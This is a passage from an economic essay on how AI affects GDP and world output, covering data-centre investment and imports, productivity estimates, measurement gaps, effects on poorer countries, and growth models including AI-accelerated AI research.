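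Some well-known estimates are much higher. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, attributed about 90 percent of growth in the first half of 2025 to data centres and related investment. His figure does not subtract imported equipment. Growth was also weak in those two quarters, averaging 1.6 percent, so any contribution makes up a larger share of it. After subtracting imports, technology investment added an average of 0.45 percentage points, or a little over a quarter of growth.

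The largest technology investment boom in decades continued in 2026. Investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter, and spending on software at 9.6 percent, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. But imports of chips and computers also rose. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that these imports offset the investment almost exactly in the revised figures, so the boom may have added almost nothing directly to US growth that quarter.

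The gross spending matters more for gross world product, because one country's imports are another's exports. Servers assembled in Mexico, for example, count as imports in the United States but add to Mexico's GDP.

Data centres can also displace other construction. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that businesses in parts of the country can't find enough construction workers, and that spending on structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. If a builder moves from houses to data centres, the houses that don't get built reduce the net gain to GDP. Demand for chips also pushed computer prices up at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter, after a period of decline. But Baker thinks AI has increased consumer spending by raising share prices, which makes households that own shares richer. A fall in share prices would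 reverse that effect.

This spending doesn't measure how useful AI is. Two data centres that cost the same add the same amount to GDP during construction, even if hospitals later use one heavily and the other stands idle. The spending shows what investors expect AI to earn, and they may be wrong.

#### When the data centres open

Once built, a data centre also adds to GDP by selling computing services. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building and cooling, and around $0.2 million a year to run. It rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year, so a fully used rack earns back its cost in less than a year. They conclude that sales of AI services could soon add about as much to GDP as the construction did.

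That conclusion depends on who buys the services. A household's subscription to a chatbot is consumption, so it counts towards GDP. But if a law firm buys a $1,000 subscription, the software is an input to its legal work, like flour in a loaf of bread. The AI company's contribution to GDP rises by $1,000, the law firm's falls by $1,000, and total GDP rises only if the firm gets more work done or saves on something else.

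Carpinelli and colleagues assume that final users buy a large share of AI services, because other businesses are only beginning to adopt them. That assumption becomes less accurate as businesses adopt more AI. The high rents may also not last once more data centres open. They also exclude any effect of AI on its users' productivity, which they consider too recent to measure.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

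In the Census Bureau's surveys, the share of US firms that use AI rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in late 2025, though the questions changed during that period. The share has kept rising in 2026. In the survey for 2022, almost a quarter of firms didn't know whether they used AI.

Surveys of workers give higher figures. The Economist cites a study that found 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier. But only about 13 percent of working-age adults used it every day. Workers used generative AI in 5.7 percent of all working hours in mid-2025, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024.

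*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), as reported by The Economist, found that nine out of ten senior managers have so far seen no measurable improvement in labour productivity from AI. It also found that executives spend only about an hour and a half a week using AI.

The survey figures allow a rough estimate of AI's effect. The share of working hours with AI rose by 1.6 percentage points. Reviews of experience in workplaces find that AI raises productivity by an average of 15 to 30 percent when people use it. Multiplying the two gives

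0.016 × 0.15 = 0.24 percent and 0.016 × 0.30 = 0.48 percent

The Economist estimates that AI added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the year. It considers this almost certainly too high, because the calculation assumes that people put all the time they save to productive use. Some of that time goes into checking and correcting poor output.

Korinek and colleagues' figures for mid-2026 imply a smaller effect. With these figures, their formula gives a total TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent since AI began to spread, or roughly 0.1 percentage points a year.

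The two estimates differ mainly because they measure AI use differently. A lawyer who asks a chatbot one question during an hour of work may report the whole hour as involving AI, while Korinek and colleagues try to count only the work that AI affects. The survey of hours is also more than a year old, and coding agents have improved greatly since, so AI's contribution is probably larger now than in mid-2025.

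### What GDP misses

GDP excludes some benefits of AI by definition. Suppose a family pays a tax preparer $300 a year, then does the same work itself with a free chatbot. The family gets the same tax return, but consumption falls by $300. GDP recovers only if the family spends the money on something else and the tax preparer finds other work. If a free chatbot explains a hospital letter to someone who couldn't afford an adviser, that person benefits but GDP doesn't change.

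These benefits could be as large as the measured ones. If 100 million Americans each saved an hour a week at home, and each hour were worth $20, the benefit would be about $104 billion a year, or about a third of 1 percent of US GDP. That is similar to the TFP gain that Korinek and colleagues' figures imply. The time saved would make people better off without raising gross world product.

Other benefits belong in GDP but are hard to measure. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so an error in the index causes an error in measured output. If a $20 subscription buys a much better AI model this year than last, its true price has fallen, but statisticians who don't adjust for quality will record no change in output. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. If a program costs 10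 percent more because it does 10 percent more, the increase is extra output, but without a quality adjustment, statisticians will count it as inflation.

Price cuts can also make output look lower than it is. If accountants use AI and charge 20 percent less for the same audits, their revenue falls by 20 percent but their output doesn't change. Unless the price index captures the whole discount, they will seem to produce less. Soto and colleagues warn of this problem in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue.

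AI is particularly hard to measure because many companies give it away or bundle it with other products. A business may get an AI assistant as part of its office software, with no separate price on the bill. Highfill and Samuels recommend that surveys ask businesses the same questions every year and that statisticians separate companies that produce AI from those that use it. Better statistics helped reveal the benefits of computers in the 1990s. In 1999, for example, the Bureau of Economic Analysis began to count software as an investment.

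Statistics can miss some output without making measured growth too low. They already missed much of the value of free and improving products before AI, from search engines to phone cameras. Measured growth falls further below true growth only if the uncounted output is growing faster than it used to. AI may well have widened the gap between measured and true growth, but nobody has shown that the gap is large enough to hide a productivity boom.

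### What a small or large effect would look like by now

Productivity growth is now close to its average. That would be expected if AI's eventual effect on productivity is small, but also if the effect will be large and most businesses haven't yet reorganised their work, as happened for years with electricity and computers. Anthropic's three scenarios all start from the same measurements of AI use in 2026 but differ widely by 2030.

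The figures are evidence against AI already having a very large effect. If AI had added 2 percentage points to productivity growth over the past year, growth without AI would have been only 0.4 percent, far below even the weak growth of the 2010s. Measurement errors could hide part of such an effect, but probably not most of it.

Smaller effects are much harder to detect. Suppose annual productivity growth varies with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point for reasons unrelated to AI, and economists know what average growth would have been without AI. Over n years, the random error in average growth is 1/√n percentage points. AI's effect becomes reasonably clear when it is twice as large as that error.

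| Extra growth from AI | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points a year | 400 |
| 0.25 points a year | 64 |
| 0.5 points a year | 16 |
| 1 point a year | 4 |
| 2 points a year | 1 |

An effect of 0.07 points a year, Acemoglu's estimate, would never show in national figures, and economists would have to infer it from studies of firms and tasks. Even the Economist's estimate of up to 0.5 points would take well over a decade to confirm. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025* reported productivity growth of 2.1 percent over the year, and a single revision in December raised that to 2.4 percent. That 0.3-point change is within the range of estimates for AI's entire contribution.

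More detailed figures could give an earlier answer. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening productivity gap between industries that AI affects a lot and those it affects little, productivity gains that accompany AI investment, and lasting changes in jobs among the workers most exposed to AI. The gap hasn't clearly widened yet, though the information sector may be an early exception. The share of working hours that involve AI is also worth tracking, because it has to rise a lot before AI can have a large effect.

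Workers' share of income is a less helpful guide to AI's effect. It fell to 52.7 percent of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' records began in 1947. (The Bureau's measure differs from the one behind the 60 percent in Anthropic's model.) Large-scale automation would lower the share, but so would anything else that raises profits faster than pay, and the share was falling long before generative AI.

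In Anthropic's substantial scenario, US growth doubles, adding about 2 percentage points a year. An increase that large would show in the national figures within a year or two of starting. Economists would still have to work out how much of it came from building data centres and how much from using them.

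## Would gains in the leading economies carry over to the whole world?

Most estimates of AI's effect on output are for the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's total. If AI raised American GDP by 8.3 percent, as in Anthropic's substantial scenario, and had no effect elsewhere, gross world product would rise by only about 2 percent. Any further gain depends on nearly 200 other economies, many of which have lower wages, fewer office jobs and worse internet connections.

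### Adding up the world

The world's gain is the average of each country's gain, weighted by its share of world output. Suppose economies that produce 60 percent of the total gain 8 percent, and the rest gain 2 percent:

0.60 × 8 + 0.40 × 2 = 5.6 percent

To calculate countries' shares of gross world product, economists have to convert each country's output into one currency, and the shares depend on the conversion method. A haircut that costs $30 in Chicago might cost $3 in Lagos. At market exchange rates, the Lagos haircut counts for a tenth as much as the Chicago one. Purchasing power parity (PPP) values the same goods at the same prices everywhere, so the two haircuts count equally.

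The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, projects that the world will produce $126 trillion this year at market exchange rates and $223 trillion at PPP. Market rates inflate the high-income economies' share of the world total by nearly 16 percentage points because prices are high in rich countries, according to the World Bank's *ICP 2021*, a comparison of prices across countries.

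The table repeats the example with actual shares. The market-rate shares are for 2024 and come from METI, Japan's trade ministry, which calculated them from IMF data. The PPP shares are for 2025 and come directly from the IMF.

| Economies that gain 8% (all others gain 2%) | Share at market rates | World gain | Share at PPP | World gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% | 3.6% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
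| All advanced economies | 58% | 5.5% | 39.4% | 4.4% |
| Advanced economies and China | 75% | 6.5% | 59.0% | 5.5% |

Market rates are the better guide to who can afford chips and oil, which sell at world prices. PPP is closer to the quantity of goods and services people get, and the IMF uses it for its headline growth figures. PPP gives more weight to fast-growing economies such as India, so measured world growth is higher. In the April figures, world output grows by 3.1 percent in 2026 at PPP but by 2.6 percent at market rates. Doubling the growth rate would mean reaching 6.2 percent at PPP or 5.2 percent at market rates.

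China contributes more to gross world product than any other economy outside the rich world, and it is already investing heavily in AI. China and the United States have together built 57 percent of the world's new data centres since 2024, according to *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS on the IMF's October outlook.

### Why AI may automate less in poorer countries

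A business automates a task when a machine does it more cheaply than a person. Machines cost roughly the same everywhere, but wages vary between countries. A warehouse robot that costs $15,000 a year and replaces one worker saves money where that worker costs $40,000 a year and loses money where the worker costs $4,000.

Low wages should delay the adoption of chatbots for office work far less than the adoption of robots. Suppose AI can draft a letter for 10 cents that would take a clerk half an hour. AI saves 99 percent of the cost if the clerk earns $20 an hour, and still saves 90 percent if the clerk earns $2. Someone has to check the letter, but that also costs less where wages are low.

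The kind of work people do is probably a bigger obstacle to gains from chatbots. In poorer countries, more people farm, build or sell from a stall, often in businesses that keep no digital records. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) cites estimates that AI could affect about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging and developing ones, and 26 percent in low-income countries.

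If gains were proportional to those figures, an 8 percent gain in advanced economies would imply a 5.3 percent gain in emerging and developing economies. Gross world product would then rise by 6.9 percent at market exchange rates, or 6.4 percent at PPP. If people in emerging and developing economies also used AI only half as much as those in advanced economies for the work it could affect, their gain would fall to 2.7 percent. The world gain would then be 5.8 percent at market exchange rates, or 4.8 percent at PPP.

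Half as much may be too high an estimate for the poorest countries. Only one in four people in low-income countries used the internet in 2022, and these countries account for less than 1 percent of the world's use of ChatGPT. Middle-income countries, where most people live, account for 40 percent, and rich countries for about 60 percent. The middle-income share of all AI use is probably higher, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, where people use Chinese models instead.

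Data centres are even more unevenly spread. Emerging and developing economies had less than a quarter of the world's capacity in mid-2025, and low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent. An accountant in Nairobi can still use a data centre in Virginia if she has reliable power and a good connection, so the gap matters less than it may seem. But she may also need a model that works in Swahili and knows Kenyan tax law. The World Bank notes that software developed for rich countries, often with English-language data, may need a lot of adapting. Few studies have estimated productivity gains for poorer economies, and those that have generally find much smaller gains than in rich ones.

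### Where experts are scarce

AI could also add more in poorer countries, because they have fewer doctors, teachers and lawyers per person. A chatbot that explains a rash may save a patient in a rich country a visit to the doctor, but in a district with one doctor for tens of thousands of people, it may give advice that the patient would otherwise not get.

Hulten's theorem doesn't count gains from services that were previously too expensive for anyone to buy. Suppose 1,000 villagers would each pay up to $2 for medical advice, but the nearest doctor charges $10, so nobody goes. Because the village spends nothing on advice, the formula multiplies AI's saving by a cost share of zero and gives a gain of zero. But if AI offers equally good advice for 50 cents, all 1,000 villagers buy it, and each is $1.50 better off.

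Even so, little of that benefit may appear in the country's GDP. If the villagers pay a foreign AI company, their $500 is an import, and the output counts toward the GDP of the company's home country. Their own country's GDP rises only if the advice helps people there produce more, for example by reducing the days they lose to illness.

The evidence that AI can stand in for scarce expertise is promising but narrow. The customer support agents who became about 15 percent more productive with an AI assistant worked in the Philippines, according to the World Bank. The Argentine trial also found that AI helped less educated people most. But an AI adviser made no clear difference to the average Kenyan business. An AI model can explain how to price a product, but the owner still needs customers and money for stock.

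The World Bank sees promise in "small AI", its term for cheap models that run on a phone and work with a poor connection. They could identify a crop disease from a farmer's message, tutor children or support clinics in remote areas. These uses are plausible, but it would take trials to measure how much they raise harvests or improve health.

AI-driven growth in the poorest countries would benefit many people but add little to gross world product. The IMF's group of low-income developing countries has 20 percent of the world's population but produces 4.5 percent of its output at purchasing power parity. If AI made all of their economies 20 percent larger, world output would rise by only 0.9 percent.

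### Estimates for the whole world

The World Bank's scenarios start from a slowdown in the world's potential growth, the fastest pace the economy can sustain without rising inflation. The Bank estimates that potential growth fell from 3.6 percent a year in the 2000s to 2.8 percent in the 2010s, and that it will average about 2.2 percent in the 2020s. Weaker growth in total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for more than 40 percent of the decline.

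The Bank then adds AI to a model in which any rise in TFP growth directly raises output. The first scenario adds 0.6 percentage points, the midpoint of published estimates, to annual TFP growth from 2026 to 2039, and the second adds 1 point. In the third, world TFP grows by 2.7 percent a year, matching the strongest decade on record for any economy, compared with 0.8 percent without AI.

In the first scenario, world output would be about 9 percent larger by the end of 2039 than without AI, even though potential growth would only return to its 2010s rate of about 2.8 percent.

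These estimates are weaker evidence about the world than they appear. Most of the studies behind them are about the United States, and the Bank applies the same gain to every country, an assumption it calls "especially optimistic" for emerging and developing economies. If those economies got only half the first scenario's boost, the world would gain 0.4 to 0.5 points a year instead of 0.6. But the model leaves out the extra investment that AI attracts, and including it would raise the estimates.

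The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses a model of trade between countries. In this model, AI takes over some tasks from workers, raises productivity in those tasks and makes trading cheaper, according to the method as reproduced by WITA, a trade association in Washington. The model projects that by 2040 world GDP will be 12 to 13 percent higher and trade 34 to 37 percent higher, according to Reuters' *AI set to transform global trade, says World Trade Organization report* (2025).

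The WTO's scenarios differ in how far poorer economies catch up technologically, but the world total barely changes between them, which is consistent with the poorest countries' small weight in that total. The narrow range is a poor measure of the estimate's uncertainty, because none of the scenarios considers AI turning out much better or worse than the WTO assumed.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk* reports that in January 2026 the IMF estimated AI would add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth over the medium term, depending on how quickly people adopt AI and how well countries prepare for it. In October, the IMF modelled a scenario in which AI investment pays off better and sooner than expected. In that scenario, world GDP in 2029 is 0.6 percent above the IMF's main forecast and China's is 0.7 percent above,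 according to the Chinese news site 央广网's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). These gains look small partly because the main forecast already includes an AI investment boom.

| Estimate | Extra world growth a year | Gain in world output |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, AI investment pays off well | about 0.2 points | 0.6% by 2029, on top of the main forecast |
| IMF, medium term | 0.1–0.8 points | 1–8% after ten years |
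| WTO | about 0.8 points | 12–13% by 2040 |
| World Bank, midpoint of studies | 0.6 points | about 9% by the end of 2039 |
| World Bank, optimistic | 1.0 points | about 15% by the end of 2039 |
| World Bank, strongest decade repeated | 1.9 points | about 30% by the end of 2039 |

Most of these gains would pass the lowest benchmark for a substantial effect, a few percent over a decade, but none would double the current growth rate of about 3 percent. All of the estimates are based on AI making existing work more productive, much as electricity and computers did.

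### Chips that one country buys and another makes

Some of AI's effect on output cancels out in one country's GDP but counts in another's. In the earlier example of a $10 billion data centre, the $6 billion of imported servers added nothing to US GDP. That $6 billion counts in the GDP of the countries that made the servers and their parts, so gross world product rises by the full $10 billion, provided the workers and factories would otherwise have been idle.

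IANS reports that Taiwan and South Korea supply 62 percent of the net trade in AI computing hardware, while China and the United States account for more than 75 percent of net imports. The IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7 percent in 2026, and South Korea's growth to rise from 1.1 to 3.3 percent. International Business Times' *East Asia Is Getting An AI Export Boost* (2026) describes similar gains across the region, where the World Bank now forecasts growth of 4.5 percent. American figures alone therefore understate how much the AI building boom adds to world output.

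Trade figures can overstate how far the gains spread. In an interview with the Chinese outlet Yicai, the WTO's chief economist said that trade in goods used for AI, such as chips and the machines that make them, grew by 67 percent in value in the first half of 2026. 冯 (2026) adds in *押宝AI爆发式增长，WTO首席经济学家解析关税为何对全球贸易冲击有限？* that these goods make up less than 15 percent of world goods trade but accounted for 47 percent of its growth. Part of that growth came from higher prices. The IMF finds that prices, more than volumes, drove the rise in AI hardware trade relative to world GDP. If a factory charges 30 percent more for the same 1,000 servers, income moves from the buyer's country to the seller's, but the world has no more servers than before.

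The boom has also concentrated growth in fewer countries. In October, 32 economies accounted for 95 percent of world growth, down from 54 in April, according to 央广网. Countries that import energy and make no technology have fared worst, because war has raised their fuel bills and they have no chip exports to offset the cost. If investors lost faith in AI, it would hurt the chip makers as well as the countries that build data centres.

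### When AI replaces outsourced work

AI can also move income between countries without adding much to the total. Companies in rich countries send customer support, bookkeeping and programming abroad because wages are lower there. AI does this work comparatively well, and these companies are among the most likely to have adopted it. Low wages therefore give the workers abroad less protection from being replaced by AI than they give builders or drivers in the same countries.

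Suppose an American company pays a call centre in Manila $10 million a year, then replaces it with American AI for $4 million. Suppose the chips and engineers behind the AI would otherwise have produced $4 million of other output in the United States. The company saves $6 million, which raises American output by the same amount. The Philippines loses $10 million of exports, partly offset by whatever the call centre's staff produce in their next jobs.

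| Value of what the staff produce next | Philippines | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0 | +$6 million | +$6 million |
| $8 million | −$2 million | +$6 million | +$4 million |
| $3 million | −$7 million | +$6 million | −$1 million |
| Nothing | −$10 million | +$6 million | −$4 million |

The company gains in every row, but the world gains only if the staff find work worth more than $4 million. American statistics would show a clear gain even in the last row. Reallocation matters here as it does within a country, but the workers who have to find new jobs live in a different country from the people who get the savings, so American taxes and benefits won't compensate them.

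AI could instead help the call centre keep its contract. If its staff become 15 percent more productive, it needs 13 percent fewer people to handle the same calls, and it can cut its price or take on more clients. It would still lose the contract to software that handles the calls well enough on its own at a lower price.

Outsourcing showed no sign of collapse in the first half of 2026. World exports of computer services were 18 percent higher in the first quarter than a year earlier and 12 percent higher in the second, and the IMF still describes India's services activity as robust. But these exports also include AI that American companies sell abroad, so the total could grow while outsourcing firms lose business. Figures for individual countries, such as Philippine earnings from call centres, would be a better test.

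The WTO expects AI to increase trade in services that companies can deliver online by 42 percent by 2040, more than any other kind of trade. Some of that growth could come from poorer countries. AI translation lets a small producer deal with foreign buyers without hiring an interpreter, and the WTO thinks such tools could raise export growth in low-income countries by as much as 11 percent. Le Poidevin reports for Reuters that this gain depends on those countries first improving their digital infrastructure.

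## Could task automation bring growth of ten percent a year or more?

The highest of the global estimates adds only 1.9 percentage points to annual growth. For growth to reach ten percent a year, machines would have to do so much of the work that a shortage of workers no longer limits output, or AI would have to speed up the research that improves the machines, or both.

### Machines that make machines

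A second oven lets a bakery bake more bread, but a tenth adds little if the same two bakers have to tend them all. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and it is why a country that saves more becomes richer but doesn't keep growing faster.

Now suppose machines can do every task, including baking the bread, repairing the ovens and building new ones. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much, and part of that output becomes still more machines. The economy grows at the rate

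growth = (share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines) − depreciation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the economy invests 20 percent of its output, capital loses 5 percent of its value each year, and there is about 40 cents of yearly output for each dollar of capital. With those numbers, a fully automated economy grows by 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year, which is no faster than the world grows now. Full automation alone is therefore not enough for very fast growth. But in a fully automated economy, an improvement in machines permanently raises the growth rate, rather than just the level of output as it does in an ordinary economy.

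| Yearly output per dollar of machines | Growth if the economy invests 20% | Growth if it invests 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 3% | 11% |
| $0.80 | 11% | 27% |
| $1.60 | 27% | 59% |

Trammell and Korinek find that, in many growth models, automating all production would raise growth dramatically. Automating research would bring this faster growth sooner, but might not be enough to produce it alone.

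In some models, growth can reach ten percent a year without full automation. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) proves that once machines do a large enough share of production and research, growth accelerates until output becomes infinite at a definite date. Output can't actually become infinite, so the economy would hit a limit the model leaves out, such as land or energy, before then.

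Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations with a model called GATE, in which growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The result surprised Epoch's own researchers, but a short burst of such growth is possible even when every task is essential. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, unlimited automation of 30 percent of the economy multiplies output by 1.43 before anyone changes jobs, which is about two years of 20 percent growth. To sustain that pace, AI would have to keep automating new tasks very quickly.

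### If people still have to do 5 percent of the work

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up 95 percent of costs, and people have to do the rest forever. Under the weak-links formula with σ at 0.3, output rises to about 3.6 times its old level. Growth of ten percent a year would reach that level in 13 to 14 years. Growth then falls back to the rate at which people become more productive, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year.

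That calculation assumes that everyone who used to do the other tasks stays idle. Suppose the remaining 5 percent of costs is all wages, and wages make up 60 percent of income today. The people doing the remaining tasks then earn one-twelfth of all wages. If everybody else joined them and was just as productive, twelve times as much of that work would get done, and output would rise to 43 times its old level. Growth of ten percent a year could continue for almost 40 years before output reached that level.

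The 43-fold gain requires unlimited energy and building materials, and workers who can do each other's jobs equally well, so that an accountant could rewire a house as well as an electrician. Even so, the example shows that permanent weak links don't rule out decades of very fast growth. How long that growth lasts depends heavily on whether people move to the tasks that machines can't do.

Research has weak links too. Even if AI designs a thousand drugs in an afternoon, clinical trials still take months because researchers must wait to see whether patients recover or fall ill. Aghion and colleagues show that slow tasks like these trials can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates much of the work of producing ideas.

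### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti modeled how fast automation might raise growth. In their model, a fixed share of output pays for research, and new ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and so funds more research. This loop slows because each new idea makes the next one harder to find and because, with σ at 0.3, the tasks that people still do limit how much the automated tasks can raise output.

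They ran two versions of the model. One continues the pattern of American private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Yearly fall in the share of tasks people do, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
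| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |

In the computer version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The two versions differ in how strongly growth feeds further growth, which Jones and Tonetti measure with a number called Φ. When total output grows by 1 percent, the extra research and automation eventually raise output per person by Φ percent, which pays for another round of research, and so on. Each round is smaller than the last if Φ is below 1 and larger if Φ is above 1, in which case growth explodes.

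Φ is 2.06 in the computer version and 0.95 in the slower version. With population growing by 1 percent a year, the rounds in the slower version add up to 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ and so on, or 19 percent a year. Growth approaches that rate only in the very long run and is still just 2.5 percent in 2075.

The slower version is therefore close to an explosive one. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, Φ would reach 1 if ideas improved machines about 6 percent more strongly than they assume, and nobody can measure that effect so precisely. The explosion would still be far off. In this version, growth follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or only 97 percent of them. For growth in the 2030s, the speed of automation matters much more than its final limit.

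The dates in the computer version are already too early. Its simulated economy starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, but American output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019. If the simulated path began in 2027 instead, it would reach 6 percent growth around 2037 and nearly 10 percent around 2047.

The 9.5-point lead of machines in the computer industry is also uncertain because it relies on ChatGPT's estimates. Jones and Tonetti describe their two versions as extremes and expect a mix of both. But the computer industry's past is an upper limit only if AI improves machines no faster than earlier computers did, and AI now helps do the research.

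### AI that speeds up AI research

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and it takes 12 months to make the software twice as good. The AI researchers then get twice as much done each month. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. If this pattern held indefinitely, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

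Whether progress speeds up thus depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* (2025) gives rough odds, based on judgment rather than measurement, that three such loops can sustain acceleration. The odds are about 50 percent for better software alone, about 65 percent for AI that designs better chips, and about 80 percent for AI that helps to produce more chips.

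*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a whole economy. In its model, progress in one field helps research in others, as when better software helps engineers design chips, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the condition more simply, saying that each dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

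In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5 percent of the work in other fields, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this as long as automation takes over tasks fast enough.

This is consistent with Jones and Tonetti, whose model also produces explosive growth once automation is fast. The two teams disagree about how fast automation will be. Jones and Tonetti base its pace on the past 70 years, while Davidson and colleagues base it on AI itself. The historical pace seems too slow for software research, where AI already does a great deal. But trends in AI software are a poor guide to how fast anyone can build power stations, and six years is very little time for a physical economy to change.

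#### METR's findings at Anthropic

The best evidence that the first loop has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff examined internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

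Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of test results have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4.

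METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions.

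The finding surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, extrapolating it would bring superintelligence within a year. She calls the extrapolation naive, but it shows how much the forecast depends on whether each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

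A doubling is large enough to take the feedback loop seriously, but it doesn't show whether the loop can sustain itself. AI research could speed up once, as researchers hand over the tasks AI does well, and then continue at the new pace. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, unlike the choice of a research direction, where a company gains little from making the wrong choice faster.

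Faster AI research also has to reach the rest of the economy before it raises output. If AI doubled the amount of research in every field, the stock of ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model would at first grow by 2 percent a year instead of 1. But because ideas get harder to find, that doubling would eventually raise the stock by only 26 percent. Research would have to keep doubling for growth to stay high.

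### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Moll and Imas agree that growth theory allows double-digit growth, and they expect AI's abilities to keep improving very fast. They nevertheless think that growth above ten percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4 to 5 percent in advanced economies more reasonable. In their view, models with explosive growth depend on five assumptions, which all have to hold:

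1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
4. AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

A list like this can make an outcome look less likely than it is. The five conditions are likely to hold or fail together, because AI that can automate research would probably also be good at designing robots and defending computers. If the conditions were independent and each had a 60 percent chance, all five would hold only 8 percent of the time.

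#### Automation of the whole economy, including robots

Automating office work alone can't sustain growth of ten percent a year for long. With σ at 0.3, unlimited cognitive work raises output by only 19 percent if nobody changes jobs, which is about two years of growth at that rate. Longer growth would require either a very large number of workers to change jobs or capable robots.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, an economist who studies AI, expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year. But Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

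Money is a smaller obstacle than factory capacity. A billion robots at $20,000 each would cost $20 trillion, about a sixth of one year's world output, and companies could spread the cost over a decade. But if factories made 100,000 capable robots next year and doubled production every year, they would need more than 13 years to make a billion. If production tripled every year, they would need nine. Few industries have grown that fast for so long, although robots that help to build robot factories could make such growth easier.

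The shortage of robots makes ten percent growth of world output very hard to reach in the next five years. People who expect explosive growth can reasonably argue that by the late 2030s, growth could pass ten percent well before there are a billion robots, if the number of robots is rising quickly.

#### What people spend their money on

The second condition again concerns Baumol's cost disease. Suppose productivity grows by 15 percent a year in the automated part of the economy and by 2 percent in the rest. Overall growth is ten percent only if the automated part receives 62 percent of all spending. With σ at 0.5, that share falls to 47 percent after ten years, and overall growth falls to 8 percent.

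Moll and Imas name three kinds of spending that could take up the rest: spending on jobs that are too messy to automate, on services that lose their value when a machine provides them (such as a therapist's attention), and on physical inputs that are scarce no matter who uses them.

Energy is the scarce input that people discuss most. If output grew by ten percent a year and each unit of output took 2 percent less energy than the year before, energy use would rise by almost 8 percent a year and triple within 15 years. Robots that can build solar farms and power lines would ease the shortage, but only after companies had built the robots. A shortage of land would be harder to ease, because machines can't make more land where people want to live.

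The best answer to this condition is that AI could create new things to buy. People in 1900 spent nothing on air travel or antibiotics. If AI invents products that people want as much as a bigger house, spending could stay with the automated industries. So far the evidence is against this, since services have kept taking a larger share of spending despite many new products.

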